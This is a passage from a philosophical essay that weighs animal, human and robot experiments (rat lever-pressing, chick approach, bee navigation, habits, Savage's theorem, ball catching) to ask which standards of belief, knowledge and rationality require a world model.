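4. The experimenters count the presses.

The rats that no longer liked the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than the others. The result was the same in a second experiment, in which the two foods alternated within each session.

No pellets arrived during the test, so the rats could not have learned by pressing that the lever now brought something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings sugar and that sugar is disgusting. The second group rules out the possibility that illness just makes rats less active. A model-free agent would have failed the test, because nothing that happens while the lever is away can change the value it has stored for pressing.

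But earlier attempts to get this result had all failed. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, attribute those failures to how the rats earned their food. The early experiments used interval schedules, in which a new pellet becomes available only after some time has passed, much as a flower emptied by a bee takes time to refill with nectar. Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, in which each press has a fixed chance of producing a pellet.

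If B is the number of presses a minute and each has a one-in-ten chance of success, the rat earns 0.1 × B pellets a minute. Going from 10 presses to 20 doubles its earnings from one pellet to two. For an interval schedule, a common formula is B/(tB + a), where t is the average wait and a is a constant that depends on the experiment. If both are 1, going from 10 presses to 20 raises earnings only from 0.91 pellets a minute to 0.95. Perez and Dickinson suggest that rats learn what pressing does by noticing whether they get more food when they press more, and on an interval schedule they get hardly any more.

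In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues trained pairs of rats so that each press was equally likely to produce food on the ratio and interval schedules. Spoiling the food still reduced pressing only in the rats on the ratio schedule. So it seems a rat can press a lever hundreds of times for food without learning that pressing brings food.

Rats can also keep working for a food when they have reason to want it less. Hurley describes experiments in which rats that had come to associate sugar with nausea immediately stopped approaching the place where it arrived, but kept pressing the lever for it. They pressed less only after they had encountered the sugar again. Similarly, *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports that rats that were no longer very hungry pressed as much as hungry ones, unless they had previously eaten the pellets when less hungry. Rats apparently have to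 learn from experience that they don't much want pellets when they are full.

An experimenter who didn't know this might conclude that the rats were acting from habit. Heyes and Dickinson (1995) cite this kind of mistake in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* as a reason to be cautious about negative results.

### Breaking the link

A rat might pass the food test without any belief about what pressing does. Perhaps the sight of the lever reminds it of sugar, and the thought of sugar now puts it off. In *Actions and Habits*, Dickinson and Pérez therefore require evidence that the effect depends on the relation between the action and its outcome.

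In 1996, Dickinson and colleagues gave rats a single pole that they could push left for one food and right for another. When the experimenters spoiled one of the foods, the rats pushed less often in the direction that had produced it. The sight of the pole cannot explain this, because the rats saw the same pole whichever way they pushed.

Another method is to make the action pointless while still delivering food. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual version, in which an animal learns to press a lever for food and then starts to get the same food without pressing. If a press produces a pellet one time in twenty, and a pellet is just as likely to arrive in a moment when the rat does nothing, pressing makes no difference to how much food it gets. Rats then press less, even though some of their presses are still followed by food.

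*Controlling one's world* reports a version of this experiment in which marmosets that had learned one action for each of two juices were given free juice. They responded less when the free juice was the kind they were working for than when it was the other kind. Thirst or boredom would have affected both cases equally.

These results fit a fairly modest idea of belief. de Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, argue that associations can function as beliefs about actions, since thinking of a response can bring its outcome to mind. Fodor would want more, because an association between pressing and sugar is not a sentence with parts that the rat can rearrange. Davidson would have denied that a rat has beliefs, whatever tests it passes, because it has no language. But the association lets the rat predict what pressing will bring, so it is a small part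 of a world model.

### Chicks through the looking-glass

Approaching food looks at least as purposeful as pressing a lever. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested whether it is, using 40 hungry chicks in a long, narrow alley. Whenever a chick moved, a motor moved the food cup in the same direction. For 20 of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did. If the cup was 20 centimetres away and a chick walked 5 centimetres towards it, the gap grew to 25. The chick could reach the cup only by walking 20 centimetres away from it, because the cup would then travel 40 and catch up. For the other 20 chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it for longer than usual.

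Each chick had ten attempts a day for ten days, with a minute for each. The chicks in the second group reached the food on well over 90% of attempts. Those in the first group kept chasing it away, and succeeded on 22% of attempts when all their visible surroundings moved with the cup and 35% when the cup moved alone. When Hershberger switched the motor off, nearly all of them walked straight to the food.

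One chick in the first group did find a solution. It turned to face the wall and sidestepped, keeping its eyes off the cup, until a piece of glitter tape above the cup was directly in front of it. It failed on only six of its last 60 attempts. But whenever it lowered its head too early and saw the cup at a distance, it chased it as the others did.

Heyes and Dickinson took such cases to show that approaching food does not depend on a belief that approaching will get it. According to Hurley, rats also keep approaching the place where food usually arrives even if approaching makes the experimenter withhold it, although they stop pressing a lever that no longer works. Approach therefore fails the test of belief, though it passes the test of desire more easily than lever pressing does.

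The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected in 1995 that no single experiment can refute a claim about an animal's beliefs, because one can always revise some other assumption instead. They also thought Heyes and Dickinson paid too little attention to how animals live and how they evolved. The chicks reached the food on about 30% of attempts, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works.

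Heyes and Dickinson reply that they never claimed any experiment was decisive. They think the danger is in attributing beliefs too readily. People find it natural to see purposes even in a sunflower that turns to the sun, so anyone who thinks beliefs are real must say what evidence would count against an animal having one.

They answer the point about the 30% with records of a pigeon that had learned that a small light meant food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked at the light. It pecked, got nothing and eventually stopped. Food then followed the light again, which started the pigeon pecking again. This happened twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had been acting on a belief about pecking, getting food when it held back should have taught it to keep holding back.

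This is a good reply to the suggestion that the pigeon believed pecking worked. But it leaves open the possibility that the pigeon believed the light meant food and pecked automatically in response to that belief, as a person's mouth waters at the thought of lunch. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could tell such a response from one caused by a state with no content, and they are right that pecking alone couldn't show the difference. But if the pigeon also used the light's connection with food in some other way that made sense, its pecking would be poor evidence that it didn't believe the light meant food.

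Allen argues elsewhere that researchers should not fix a definition before doing the experiments. Chemists who had defined gold by its colour and density could not have discovered that what mattered was its atomic structure. Allen would look for other signs, such as whether an animal ever distrusts its own senses. Low-ranking male vervet monkeys are gentler with an infant when they can see its mother watching through a window. After a few experiences with a one-way mirror through which the mother could see them, some males began to spend more time inspecting the mirror than with the infant. Allen presents this only as an anecdote, but it suggests that the males suspected someone they could not see might be watching.

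### Learning a maze for nothing

In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik found evidence that rats learn more than which responses lead to food. They ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. One group always found food at the end and made fewer wrong turns each day. Another group never found food and improved only a little. A third group found no food for ten days, then found it on the eleventh. On the twelfth day, these rats made about as few wrong turns as those that had found food every day.

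A simple model-free agent would not improve so fast. Without food, every reward is zero, so the values it stores for left and right turns stay at zero. When it first finds food, it raises the value of the last turn. On the next run it can raise the value of the turn before that, because that turn now leads to one with a positive value. At one choice point per run, these increases would take about two weeks to reach the entrance. The rats needed a day, so they must already have learned something about the layout while wandering unrewarded. Tolman called this latent learning.

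Some model-free agents learn faster by raising the value of every turn they took on a successful run, but they would also raise the value of their wrong turns. A more serious rival stores, for each turn, the places it has usually ended up in afterwards. Once it finds food in one of those places, it can immediately tell which turns lead there. It would pass Tolman and Honzik's test and could also pass the test with spoiled food. But its records depend on the routes it has taken, so it adapts badly when someone closes a passage.

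In another experiment that year, Tolman and Honzik used rats that knew three routes to food, the two shorter of which joined before the end. When the rats ran into a barrier beyond the join, most went back and took the longest route without first trying the second, which the barrier also blocked. This looks like an inference from a map, but later experimenters did not always get the same result. People are not perfect at adjusting to changed routes either. In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted their choices better when rewards had moved than when the connections between places had changed.

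### Two steps and a rare event

Nathaniel Daw and colleagues (2011) designed a game that separates the two ways of choosing in people. The player first picks one of two pictures. The left picture leads to one pair of new pictures 70% of the time and to another pair 30% of the time. The right picture reverses these odds. The player then picks a picture from the pair that comes up and may win money. The chance of winning with each final picture changes slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

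Choices made after a rare event help show whether a person is using a model. Suppose a woman picks the left picture, unexpectedly gets the pair that usually follows the right one, and wins. If she chooses by stored reward alone, she will tend to pick left again, because she just won after picking left. If she uses a model, she will tend to pick right, because right is more likely to lead to the pair with which she won.

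Suppose the pair she usually gets by picking left is worth 0.5 to her, and her win has raised the value of the pair she usually gets by picking right to 0.6. If she uses a model, she might calculate that picking left is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and picking right is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57.

Daw and colleagues had 17 people play 201 rounds each in a brain scanner. On the whole, a win made the players more likely to repeat their first choice, as model-free learning predicts. But this effect was stronger after a common event than after a rare one, as expected if they also used a model. Activity in the striatum, which many researchers had associated with model-free learning, reflected both kinds of calculation.

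The game does not cleanly separate planning from habit. In 2015 Thomas Akam and colleagues pointed out that a player could learn from experience a rule such as "after a win with the right-hand pair, pick right", and so look like a planner without predicting anything. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in 2020 that people who received clearer instructions, with a story to explain the rare events, played almost entirely as if they used a model. Some earlier players who seemed to act from habit may therefore have been using a wrong model.

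### Does the honeybee have a map?

Researchers usually test whether honeybees have a mental map by carrying them somewhere unexpected. A bee that only remembers the direction and distance from the hive to its food should set off on the same course wherever it starts, while a bee with a map could work out a new course.

In 1986 James Gould caught bees as they left the hive for a familiar feeding place and released them at a different spot, out of sight of the food. Most flew towards the food, and Gould concluded that they had a map. Fred Dyer repeated the experiment in 1991 with a release site in a quarry, where the bees took the compass direction that would have been right from the hive. Bees that Dyer released at a site with a wide view did better. Perhaps Gould's bees had only recognised distant landmarks that they normally saw on the way to the food.

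Randolf Menzel and colleagues (2005) tracked displaced bees by radar over much longer flights. The bees first flew the course they had been about to fly when caught, which took them to the wrong place. After searching for a while, many flew straight home from wherever they were, though some went to the feeding place first. Menzel's group saw this choice of destinations as evidence of a map.

Holk Cruse and Rüdiger Wehner answered in 2011 with a computer simulation of an insect that stores separate vectors and landmark memories and never combines them into a map. The simulated insect could also take new shortcuts. Menzel and others then anaesthetised bees for several hours, which made their internal clocks run late and disrupted their use of the sun as a compass. The bees started in the wrong direction but got home about as fast as untreated bees. Critics replied that the bees could have steered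 by the skyline.

Recent evidence is mixed on whether bees use a map of the landscape when they follow a dance. In 2023 Menzel's group moved bees that had followed a dance but had not yet visited the food, and the bees tended to search towards its real location. The distance and direction given in the dance would not have been enough to locate the food from their new starting point, so they seem to have related the dance to their knowledge of the landscape. But when Hadjitofi and colleagues forced bees through a detour in 2025, the bees could have turned towards the food without a map, by keeping a running total of the distance and direction they had already flown.

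It is fairly clear, then, that bees connect what they see in unexpected places with stored information about where to go. It is not yet known whether they keep this information in one map or in many separate pieces. Heyes and Dickinson would add that a map is not yet a belief. The map guides bees well where they evolved, but natural selection could have produced this behaviour without any reasoning by the bee. Heyes and Dickinson would want to see what a bee does when the usual connection between flying somewhere and finding food no longer holds.

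### Habits in people

Everyday slips suggest that people often act without consulting what they know. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) borrow the example of a professor who tries to enter a building by the usual door despite knowing that builders have closed it. On most modern accounts of habit, familiar surroundings trigger such actions directly.

Neal, Wood and colleagues tested this in a cinema in 2011 by giving people either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as the fresh, though they said they disliked it. They ate less of the stale popcorn in a meeting room, or when they had to use their non-dominant hand. The setting and the usual movement had kept them eating popcorn they wanted no more than anyone else did.

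Creating a habit in the laboratory has been much harder. In rats, practice seems to create one. Christopher Adams found in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever pressed less once the pellets made them ill, while rats that had earned 500 pressed as much as ever. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported a similar result in people, who pressed buttons for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. After one day of practice they pressed less for that snack, but after three days they did not.

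de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then tried five times to produce habits by training people for longer, and failed every time. Four laboratories later made a joint attempt, with a plan they had registered in advance, and found no overall effect of the amount of training.

Even experiments that seem to show habits in people may not do so. *Kicking the habit* (2018) re-examined a test in which people had seemed to respond without regard to outcomes. Other ways of questioning them showed that they knew which outcomes went with which responses, and this knowledge could have guided what they did.

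The professor's mistake is still real. A few days of pressing buttons is very little practice compared with years of using the same door, and people in an experiment are usually paying attention. But the failures weaken the common claim that habits govern most of what people do. So far, there is much weaker evidence in people than in rats that repetition alone makes them act regardless of what they want.

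### Missing beliefs and unused ones

The professor could have told anyone who asked that the door was closed. It is simpler to say that the professor believed this throughout and failed to use the belief on the way there. Habit already explains the walk, so we don't need to suppose that the professor briefly believed the door was open.

An experiment by Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) supports this account. For four days, people practised pressing a particular key for each of several symbols. They then learned a new arrangement in which some of the keys had changed places. When they had to respond very quickly, they often pressed the old key, but when they had a fraction of a second longer, they pressed the right one. They must have known the new arrangement even when they pressed the old key, since nobody taught it to them again between the fast trials and the slow ones.

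In 2003, Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross trained rats to press a lever for food until spoiling the food no longer affected how much the rats pressed. When they temporarily switched off a small part of the frontal cortex, the rats pressed less for the spoiled food. The rats had evidently retained the link between pressing and food through all that training, but something had kept it from affecting what they did.

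If Perez and Dickinson are right, however, the rats on interval schedules had little chance to learn that pressing brings food, so they probably lacked the belief. Two rats can therefore press the same lever in the same way when one has a belief that doesn't affect its pressing and the other has no such belief. An experimenter who only spoils the food will get the same result from both.

Representationalists can easily describe the difference, since a stored state can exist without being retrieved. Schwitzgebel would treat the professor as an in-between case, like the driver who forgets that the bridge is closed. That seems less apt for the people in Hardwick's experiment, who would have to move in and out of believing within a fraction of a second. A dispositionalist could say instead that they believed in the new arrangement all along, because the dispositions that make up a belief include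 being able to act on it given a moment to think.

A person acting from habit can still have beliefs, and an agent can have a model of the world without using it. But an animal that had only habits would have no unused belief to start acting on, however much time an experimenter gave it and whichever part of its brain the experimenter switched off.

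## Which standards of knowledge and rationality need a model

A professor who walks up to a door that builders have closed wastes a minute, and a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it now finds disgusting wastes its effort. Whether either is irrational depends on what "rational" means. The behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three uses of the word in 2006:

- Philosophers and psychologists mostly judge reasoning. A belief or action is rational if the agent arrived at it for appropriate reasons.
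- Economists judge choices. An agent is rational if its choices are consistent enough to count as maximising expected utility, however it makes them.
- Biologists judge results. Behaviour is rational if it maximises fitness, which is roughly success in leaving descendants.

A honeybee that dies stinging a bear probably hasn't reasoned, but it may still be rational by the biologist's standard because it protects relatives that share its genes.

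The biologist's standard clearly doesn't require a model. Natural selection favours whatever works, and a bacterium can meet the standard by finding food efficiently or fail it by swimming towards something it cannot digest. In this respect the standard resembles Burge's natural norms. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, observes that biologists often say "optimal" instead of "rational", which avoids suggesting that the bacterium reasoned about what to do.

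### Slime moulds and honeybees

Consistent choice is a harder case, because creatures that probably have no model of the world can be inconsistent. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with no brain. It can cover more than 900 square centimetres, and it looks for food by sending out a network of tubes. Bright light damages it.

In 2011 Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman published an experiment in which slime moulds chose between 3% oatmeal in the dark and 5% oatmeal in bright light. According to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, the moulds went to each equally often. Latty and Beekman then added a third food, 1% oatmeal in the dark. The moulds rarely went to it, but about 80% of them now went to the 3% oatmeal and 20% to the 5%.

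This violates what economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a diner has no preference between soup and salad, learning that the restaurant also serves a bad sandwich should not make her prefer the soup.

Honeybees sometimes violate another principle, transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. In *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees*, Shafir (1994) gave 15 bees choices between pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much sugar water they held. Three bees preferred A to B, B to C and C to D, but D to A.

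A bee could end up with such preferences by comparing flowers on one feature at a time. Suppose A is slightly deeper than B and holds slightly more sugar water, and B differs from C, and C from D, in the same way. If the bee ignores small differences in depth, it will choose the fuller flower each time. But A is much deeper than D, and the bee may not ignore that, so it may choose D over A. Shafir took the circular preferences as evidence that bees compare flowers in roughly this way instead of giving each flower an overall value. The other 12 bees' choices were compatible with either method.

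Three bees are not many, and there is another possible explanation. A bee's ranking might vary between visits, with ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC equally likely. Each of these rankings is transitive, but the bee would still choose A over B three times in four, and likewise B over C, C over D, and D over A.

Evidence of other inconsistencies in bees is also mixed. *No evidence of a decoy effect in bees* (2026) found that adding flowers without a reward did not affect bees the way the third food affected slime moulds. Violations of transitivity are rare and disputed even in people, according to *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026).

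### Inconsistent or irrational

The money pump is the usual argument that inconsistency is a fault. Suppose a man prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and he owns B. A merchant offers him A in exchange for B and a penny. He accepts, then pays another penny to exchange A for C, and a third to exchange C for B. He now owns B again but has lost three pennies, and the merchant can repeat the trades.

Bees rarely meet merchants who could exploit inconsistent choices, and such choices may even help an animal. Veit describes a model by Alasdair Houston and colleagues of an animal trying to survive the winter. It has three ways to look for food, which differ in the chance of success and the risk of being caught by a predator. When its reserves are moderate, its best strategy includes intransitive choices. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal can violate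 both principles while getting food as fast as possible, because the options it has now may indicate what will be available soon.

Consistency isn't enough for success either, since an animal that always preferred poison to food would be consistent. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, endorse Kacelnik's conclusion that the economists' principles are neither necessary nor sufficient for well-adapted behaviour.

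R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave a human example in 1957. A man in an unfamiliar restaurant can have salmon or steak, and he chooses salmon because he doesn't trust the cook with steak. The waiter then mentions that the restaurant also serves snails and frogs' legs. The man dislikes both, but he changes his order to steak, because a kitchen that serves them is probably good. His choices have the same pattern as the slime mould's, and they are reasonable.

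The slime mould probably did not infer anything. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, offer a mechanical explanation. When one of the mould's tubes carries more fluid, it thickens and so carries even more. In their model, when there are two foods, strong feedback can commit the mould to whichever gets an early lead, even if the other is slightly better. With a third food, this commitment takes more flow, so the same flow may no longer lock in an early lead, and the better food will then win more often. Some ants recruit each other to new nests through weaker feedback, and Nicolis and colleagues think this is why those ants' colonies keep the same preferences when the number of nests changes.

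Beekman and Latty (2015), in *Brainless but Multi-Headed*, rightly call the slime mould irrational in the economist's sense. So an agent without a model can violate this standard, and a simple machine with a fixed ranking can meet it. But "irrational" is usually a criticism of how someone used what she knew, and the slime mould did not ignore anything it knew. The man in the restaurant would deserve that criticism if he changed his order even though he knew the frogs' legs came from a different kitchen.

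### Savage's theorem

Economists do often describe consistent choosers as having beliefs. The statistician Leonard Savage (1954) showed why they can. He considered an agent that ranks acts, where an act is anything that leads to a particular outcome in each state the world might be in. His conditions include these:

- The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- If two acts have the same outcome whenever it rains, the agent's preference between them depends only on what happens when it doesn't rain.
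- The agent is not indifferent between all outcomes.

If an agent meets all the conditions, there is exactly one way to assign probabilities to the states so that, with suitable utilities for the outcomes, the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of P(s) × u(s) over all states s, where P(s) is the probability of s and u(s) is the utility of the act's outcome in s.

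Suppose a woman can bet either that there is milk in the fridge or that a ticket drawn from 100 will win, with the same prize for both bets. If she prefers to bet on the milk when fewer than 70 tickets win, and on the tickets when more than 70 win, her probability for the milk is 0.7. Finding milk in the fridge is worth 10 to her, finding none is worth 0, and a sure trip to the shop is worth 6. Going to the fridge has an expected utility of 7, so she should go there first. If her probability were 0.5, she should go to the shop.

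The theorem shows that the woman chooses as if she had these probabilities. It doesn't show that anything in her corresponds to them, and it would yield the same probabilities for a machine that stored her whole ranking as a list. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, adds that the same preferences are compatible with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we simply assume that the agent maximises expected utility.

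For example, we could replace each probability p with 9p + 1. The woman's degree of belief would then be 7.3 that there is milk and 3.7 that there isn't. These add up to 11, although complete certainty would be 10. If she subtracts 1 from each degree and divides by 9 before weighing the outcomes, she will make the same choices as before.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007) argued that we should treat degree of belief as a basic concept and not define it by preferences. They imagined a Zen monk who has lost all his preferences. He still thinks that it will probably rain and that the sun will almost certainly rise, but he doesn't care what happens, so he is indifferent between all bets. Any assignment of probabilities fits his preferences equally well, yet it seems obvious that he has some degrees of belief and not others.

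A defender of the connection can say that the monk's states are beliefs because states of that kind guide choice in people who do want things. This is plausible, but it relies on what his states would do in someone else rather than on his own preferences. It suits representationalists, who already think of a belief as a state with a typical role. Dennett could point instead to what the monk would say if asked about the weather.

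Either way, the monk can reason irrationally without making an inconsistent choice. If he saw heavy clouds and heard thunder, yet became more confident that it would stay dry, he would have reasoned badly even though he had nothing to lose by it.

### Catching a ball

An agent can also succeed without prediction at a task that seems to require it. A fielder running to catch a high ball could in principle estimate its speed, direction and spin, allow for the wind, and work out where it will land. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer describes a simpler method. Once the ball is high in the air, the fielder fixes her eyes on it and runs so that the angle at which she looks up stays the same.

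Let h be the height of the ball above her eyes and d her distance from the point directly below it at eye level. If θ is the angle at which she looks up, then tan θ = h/d, so d = h/tan θ. If she keeps θ at 45 degrees, d always equals h. When the ball is 20 metres above eye level, she is 20 metres from that point, and when it has fallen to 10 metres, she is 10 metres from it. When h reaches zero, so does d, and the ball arrives in front of her face.

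Keeping the angle constant works only once the ball is on its way down. In 1996 Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed fielders and found that they followed a related rule, running so that tan θ rose at a steady rate. This works because, ignoring air resistance, tan θ rises steadily for a person standing where the ball will land. A ball that stays in the air for T seconds has a height of ½gt(T − t) after t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its horizontal distance from the landing point is v(T − t), where v is its horizontal speed. Dividing the height by the distance gives tan θ = gt/2v, which is proportional to t. If the fielder sees tan θ rising faster and faster, the ball will pass over her head and she should run back. If the rise is slowing down, she should run forward.

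She can't work out from either rule where the ball will land. Her view of the ball changes with its position, but she doesn't need a world model, and the rule stops helping if she loses sight of the ball for long.

People who call this way of catching a ball rational may be praising different things. The rule is good because it works for most high balls on most fields. An engineer who builds a robot that follows the rule deserves the credit for choosing it. The fielder may owe the rule to practice, natural selection or a coach.

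To see what she herself might deserve credit for, suppose the ball is going to clear a fence and the rule will make her run into it. If she knows the fence is there, she ought to stop, and we could blame her for carrying on. The robot has no information about the fence, so it would be odd to blame the robot.

This doesn't show that she needs a model, because a second rule could stop her before the fence. Many baseball fields have a strip of gravel in front of the fence, and a robot could stop whenever it detected gravel under its wheels. Brooks built robots from layers of such rules. But the fielder can also stop because a teammate shouts that he has the ball, because she remembers that her knee is injured, or because she has just heard that the game is over. Someone who praises her judgement, and not just the rule, is praising her ability to use whatever she knows. An inner model is the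 obvious way to have this ability, though an interpretationist would care about the ability itself and not the model.

### How much reasoning a believer must do

Nobody uses everything they know. In *Minimal Rationality* (1981), Cherniak asks how well a creature must reason to have beliefs and desires at all, and he rejects two extreme answers.

On one account of belief, a person believes whatever she would say yes to. She could then believe any number of contradictions and never act on any of her beliefs, so knowing them would not help anyone predict what she would do. On another account, a believer must do everything that would serve her desires if her beliefs were true, and must see everything that follows from those beliefs. No human could do this. A computer that checked whether 100 separate beliefs were consistent by going through every combination of true and false would have to examine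 2^100 cases, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion cases a second. Cherniak points out that even a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy would have limits of this kind.

We predict each other successfully by attributing beliefs, so Cherniak concludes that the standard we use must lie in between. A believer must attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that seem appropriate given her beliefs and desires, and must draw some of the useful conclusions. Suppose we say that someone believes that it is raining, that the dam will break if it rains, and that she will drown if the dam breaks. If she wants to live but could never put these beliefs together and run, she doesn't really have them.

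Cherniak adds that a believer must avoid enough inappropriate actions, because a creature that moved at random would eventually do something appropriate to any belief. The believer must also draw some useful conclusions. Someone who believes p and infers only "p and p", then "p and p and p", is reasoning correctly, but Cherniak denies that such a person could have beliefs.

This improves on the perfect rationality that Stich criticised. It also explains how a believer can be irrational, since she has to meet only the minimum and can fall well short of the ideal. The professor at the closed door still meets the minimum easily. So does a young child, because Cherniak allows that a creature without language can draw a conclusion by acting on it.

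The minimum requires that an agent be able to combine separate pieces of information, as with the beliefs about the rain and the dam, but it does not obviously require a world model. The need to combine information excludes the fielder's rule considered by itself and *E. coli*, whose record of past concentrations affects only its tumbling. But Cherniak offers these conditions as necessary, not sufficient, and a large enough lookup table could behave as if it met them.

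### Whether animals know things

Some philosophers think that animals know a great deal, even though "know" sounds more demanding than "believe". In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002), Hilary Kornblith starts from biologists' explanations of how animals survive. A plover that can tell a dangerous person from a harmless one does better than one that can't, and biologists naturally say that the first bird knows which is which. Kornblith holds that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable process, so the plover can know this without being able to give reasons. He also holds that natural selection has given animals many reliable processes for forming beliefs, because they can't get what they need without accurate information.

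A thermostat is also reliable, but on Kornblith's account it knows nothing unless it has beliefs. On this account, knowledge therefore requires a model if and only if belief does, because reliability doesn't add that requirement.

Other philosophers think that a person who knows something must have a reason for believing it. Keith Lehrer (1990) imagined a man called Truetemp, in whose head a surgeon has secretly put a device that measures the temperature and makes him believe the correct figure. Truetemp has no idea why these thoughts come to him and has never checked them. Lehrer says that when Truetemp thinks it is 104 degrees, his belief is true but he doesn't know that it is 104 degrees. If Lehrer is right, a reliable source of belief is not enough for knowledge, and a knower must also have some grasp of why her belief is likely to be true. She would then need to represent her evidence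 as well as the world.

Morton, in *Saving belief from (internalist) epistemology*, gives a reason to doubt that this is what we usually care about. Animals live in herds partly because a group notices more than one animal can, and people share information in a similar way by talking. People therefore need to know whose beliefs they can trust, but believers often can't explain how they got their beliefs. For example, most of us can see that a friend is annoyed without knowing how we can tell. If knowledge required reasons that the knower could give, people would know much less about each other than they seem to.

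Morton thinks only people ask whether a warning is mistaken or deceptive. But animals may do something similar. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth found in 1988 that vervet monkeys stopped responding to recordings of a particular monkey's calls after those calls had repeatedly proved false.

The reasons people give are sometimes unreliable too. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right, and 12% the pair on the far left. The shoppers explained their choices by the quality of the stockings, and hardly anyone accepted that position could have mattered. Kornblith uses findings like these to argue that reflecting on our reasons does not automatically make our beliefs more reliable.

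This is a strong argument against requiring reasons for all knowledge, but it doesn't explain why Truetemp seems ignorant. Perhaps it's because an adult who finds exact temperatures popping into his head ought to wonder where they come from. A plover can't ask that question about its eyesight, so we don't fault it for not asking. On this account, whether a believer needs reasons depends partly on what else it is able to consider.

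### The demand to revise

People ought to change their minds when the evidence goes against their beliefs. This demand, at least, may apply only to an agent with an inner state that it can revise. A doorstop has no such state, so the demand makes no sense for it.

Having a state that changes is not enough to count as revising an expectation. Beekman and Latty describe an experiment in which Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues let slime moulds crawl along a warm, damp lane and made the air cool and dry for ten minutes, three times at regular intervals. Afterwards, the moulds slowed down at about the time the next cold spell was due. One proposed explanation for this apparent expectation is that the cold spells change the channels through which fluid flows inside the mould, and that these take time to return to normal. If the effect simply wears off, the mould has not revised an expectation. To do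 that, it would have to change because the cold spell had failed to come.

Slime moulds seem closer to this when they sample food. In an experiment reported in *Decision-making without a brain* (Reid, MacDonald and colleagues, 2016), a mould compared two options by combining what it had found on repeated visits to each. What it found bore on which option was better and changed what it did next. A model-free learner does something similar when an unexpected reward raises an action's stored value. That value can be too high or too low, and experience corrects it, but the learner can't predict what its action will lead to. Meeting the demand to revise therefore doesn't require a world model.

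It is less clear who must meet this demand. If an engineer sets the learner's rate of adjustment to zero, the learner will never change its values, however often an action fails. This is a bad way to learn, but the fault is the engineer's. A man with a delusion may be just as unable to change his mind, yet we call his belief irrational. The difference may be that the man takes in the evidence, uses it for other purposes and perhaps argues against it, while the learner only receives a number that has no effect on its values.

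The lookup table is a problem for the proposal from the other direction. When it receives the information that the milk is gone, it stops recommending the fridge. An interpretationist would say that it has revised its belief as it should, while a representationalist would say that it has only moved to a different place on its tape.

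## How far the criteria reach artificial agents

Suppose the woman buys a robot to fetch her milk. Its maker could design it in any of four ways:

- A reflex robot follows a single rule, which is to drive to the fridge whenever it hears the word "milk".
- A model-free robot keeps one number for going to the fridge and another for going to the shop, and adjusts them after each trip.
- A planning robot stores where the milk is and predicts what each trip would bring.
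- A language-model robot reads her message, writes out a plan and sends commands to its motors.

On most mornings, all four designs bring her milk.

None of these robots is an agent by Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, because none maintains itself, and better planning would not change this. A robot that had to find its own power and replace its own worn parts would come closer to meeting the definition, even if it acted only by reflex. On Davidson's view, only the language model could have beliefs, because the other designs have no language. The differences between reflexes, stored values and plans therefore matter mainly to representationalists and interpretationists.

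### Reflexes, stored values and plans

The reflex robot still drives to the fridge when the milk has run out, because somebody wrote the rule and somebody said "milk". These are reasons why the robot drives there. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, warns against confusing such reasons with the reasons for which someone acts. If a man misses a lecture because he overslept, his oversleeping explains his absence, but it was not his reason for staying away.

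Representationalists will say the reflex robot has no beliefs, because nothing in it represents the milk. Bennett would also deny it beliefs, because one mechanical rule covers everything it does. Dennett might credit it with as little belief as he credited the thermostat.

The model-free robot does learn that the fridge is empty, but slowly, and telling it that the milk has gone makes no difference. Suppose its number is 0.9 for the fridge and 0.6 for the shop, a wasted trip counts as a reward of 0, and its learning rate is 0.1. The fridge's number falls to 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and then 0.59, so the robot wastes four trips before it tries the shop.

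Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that such a learner is still an agent. He contrasts it with systems trained by supervised learning, in which engineers show the system the correct output for each input. Both meet Dretske's criteria for agency, because both learn to respond to particular inputs with particular outputs. But only reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape behaviour, depends on what the outputs are good for. The model-free robot goes to the fridge because going there has brought milk, whereas a supervised robot would go because the engineer's examples included doing so.

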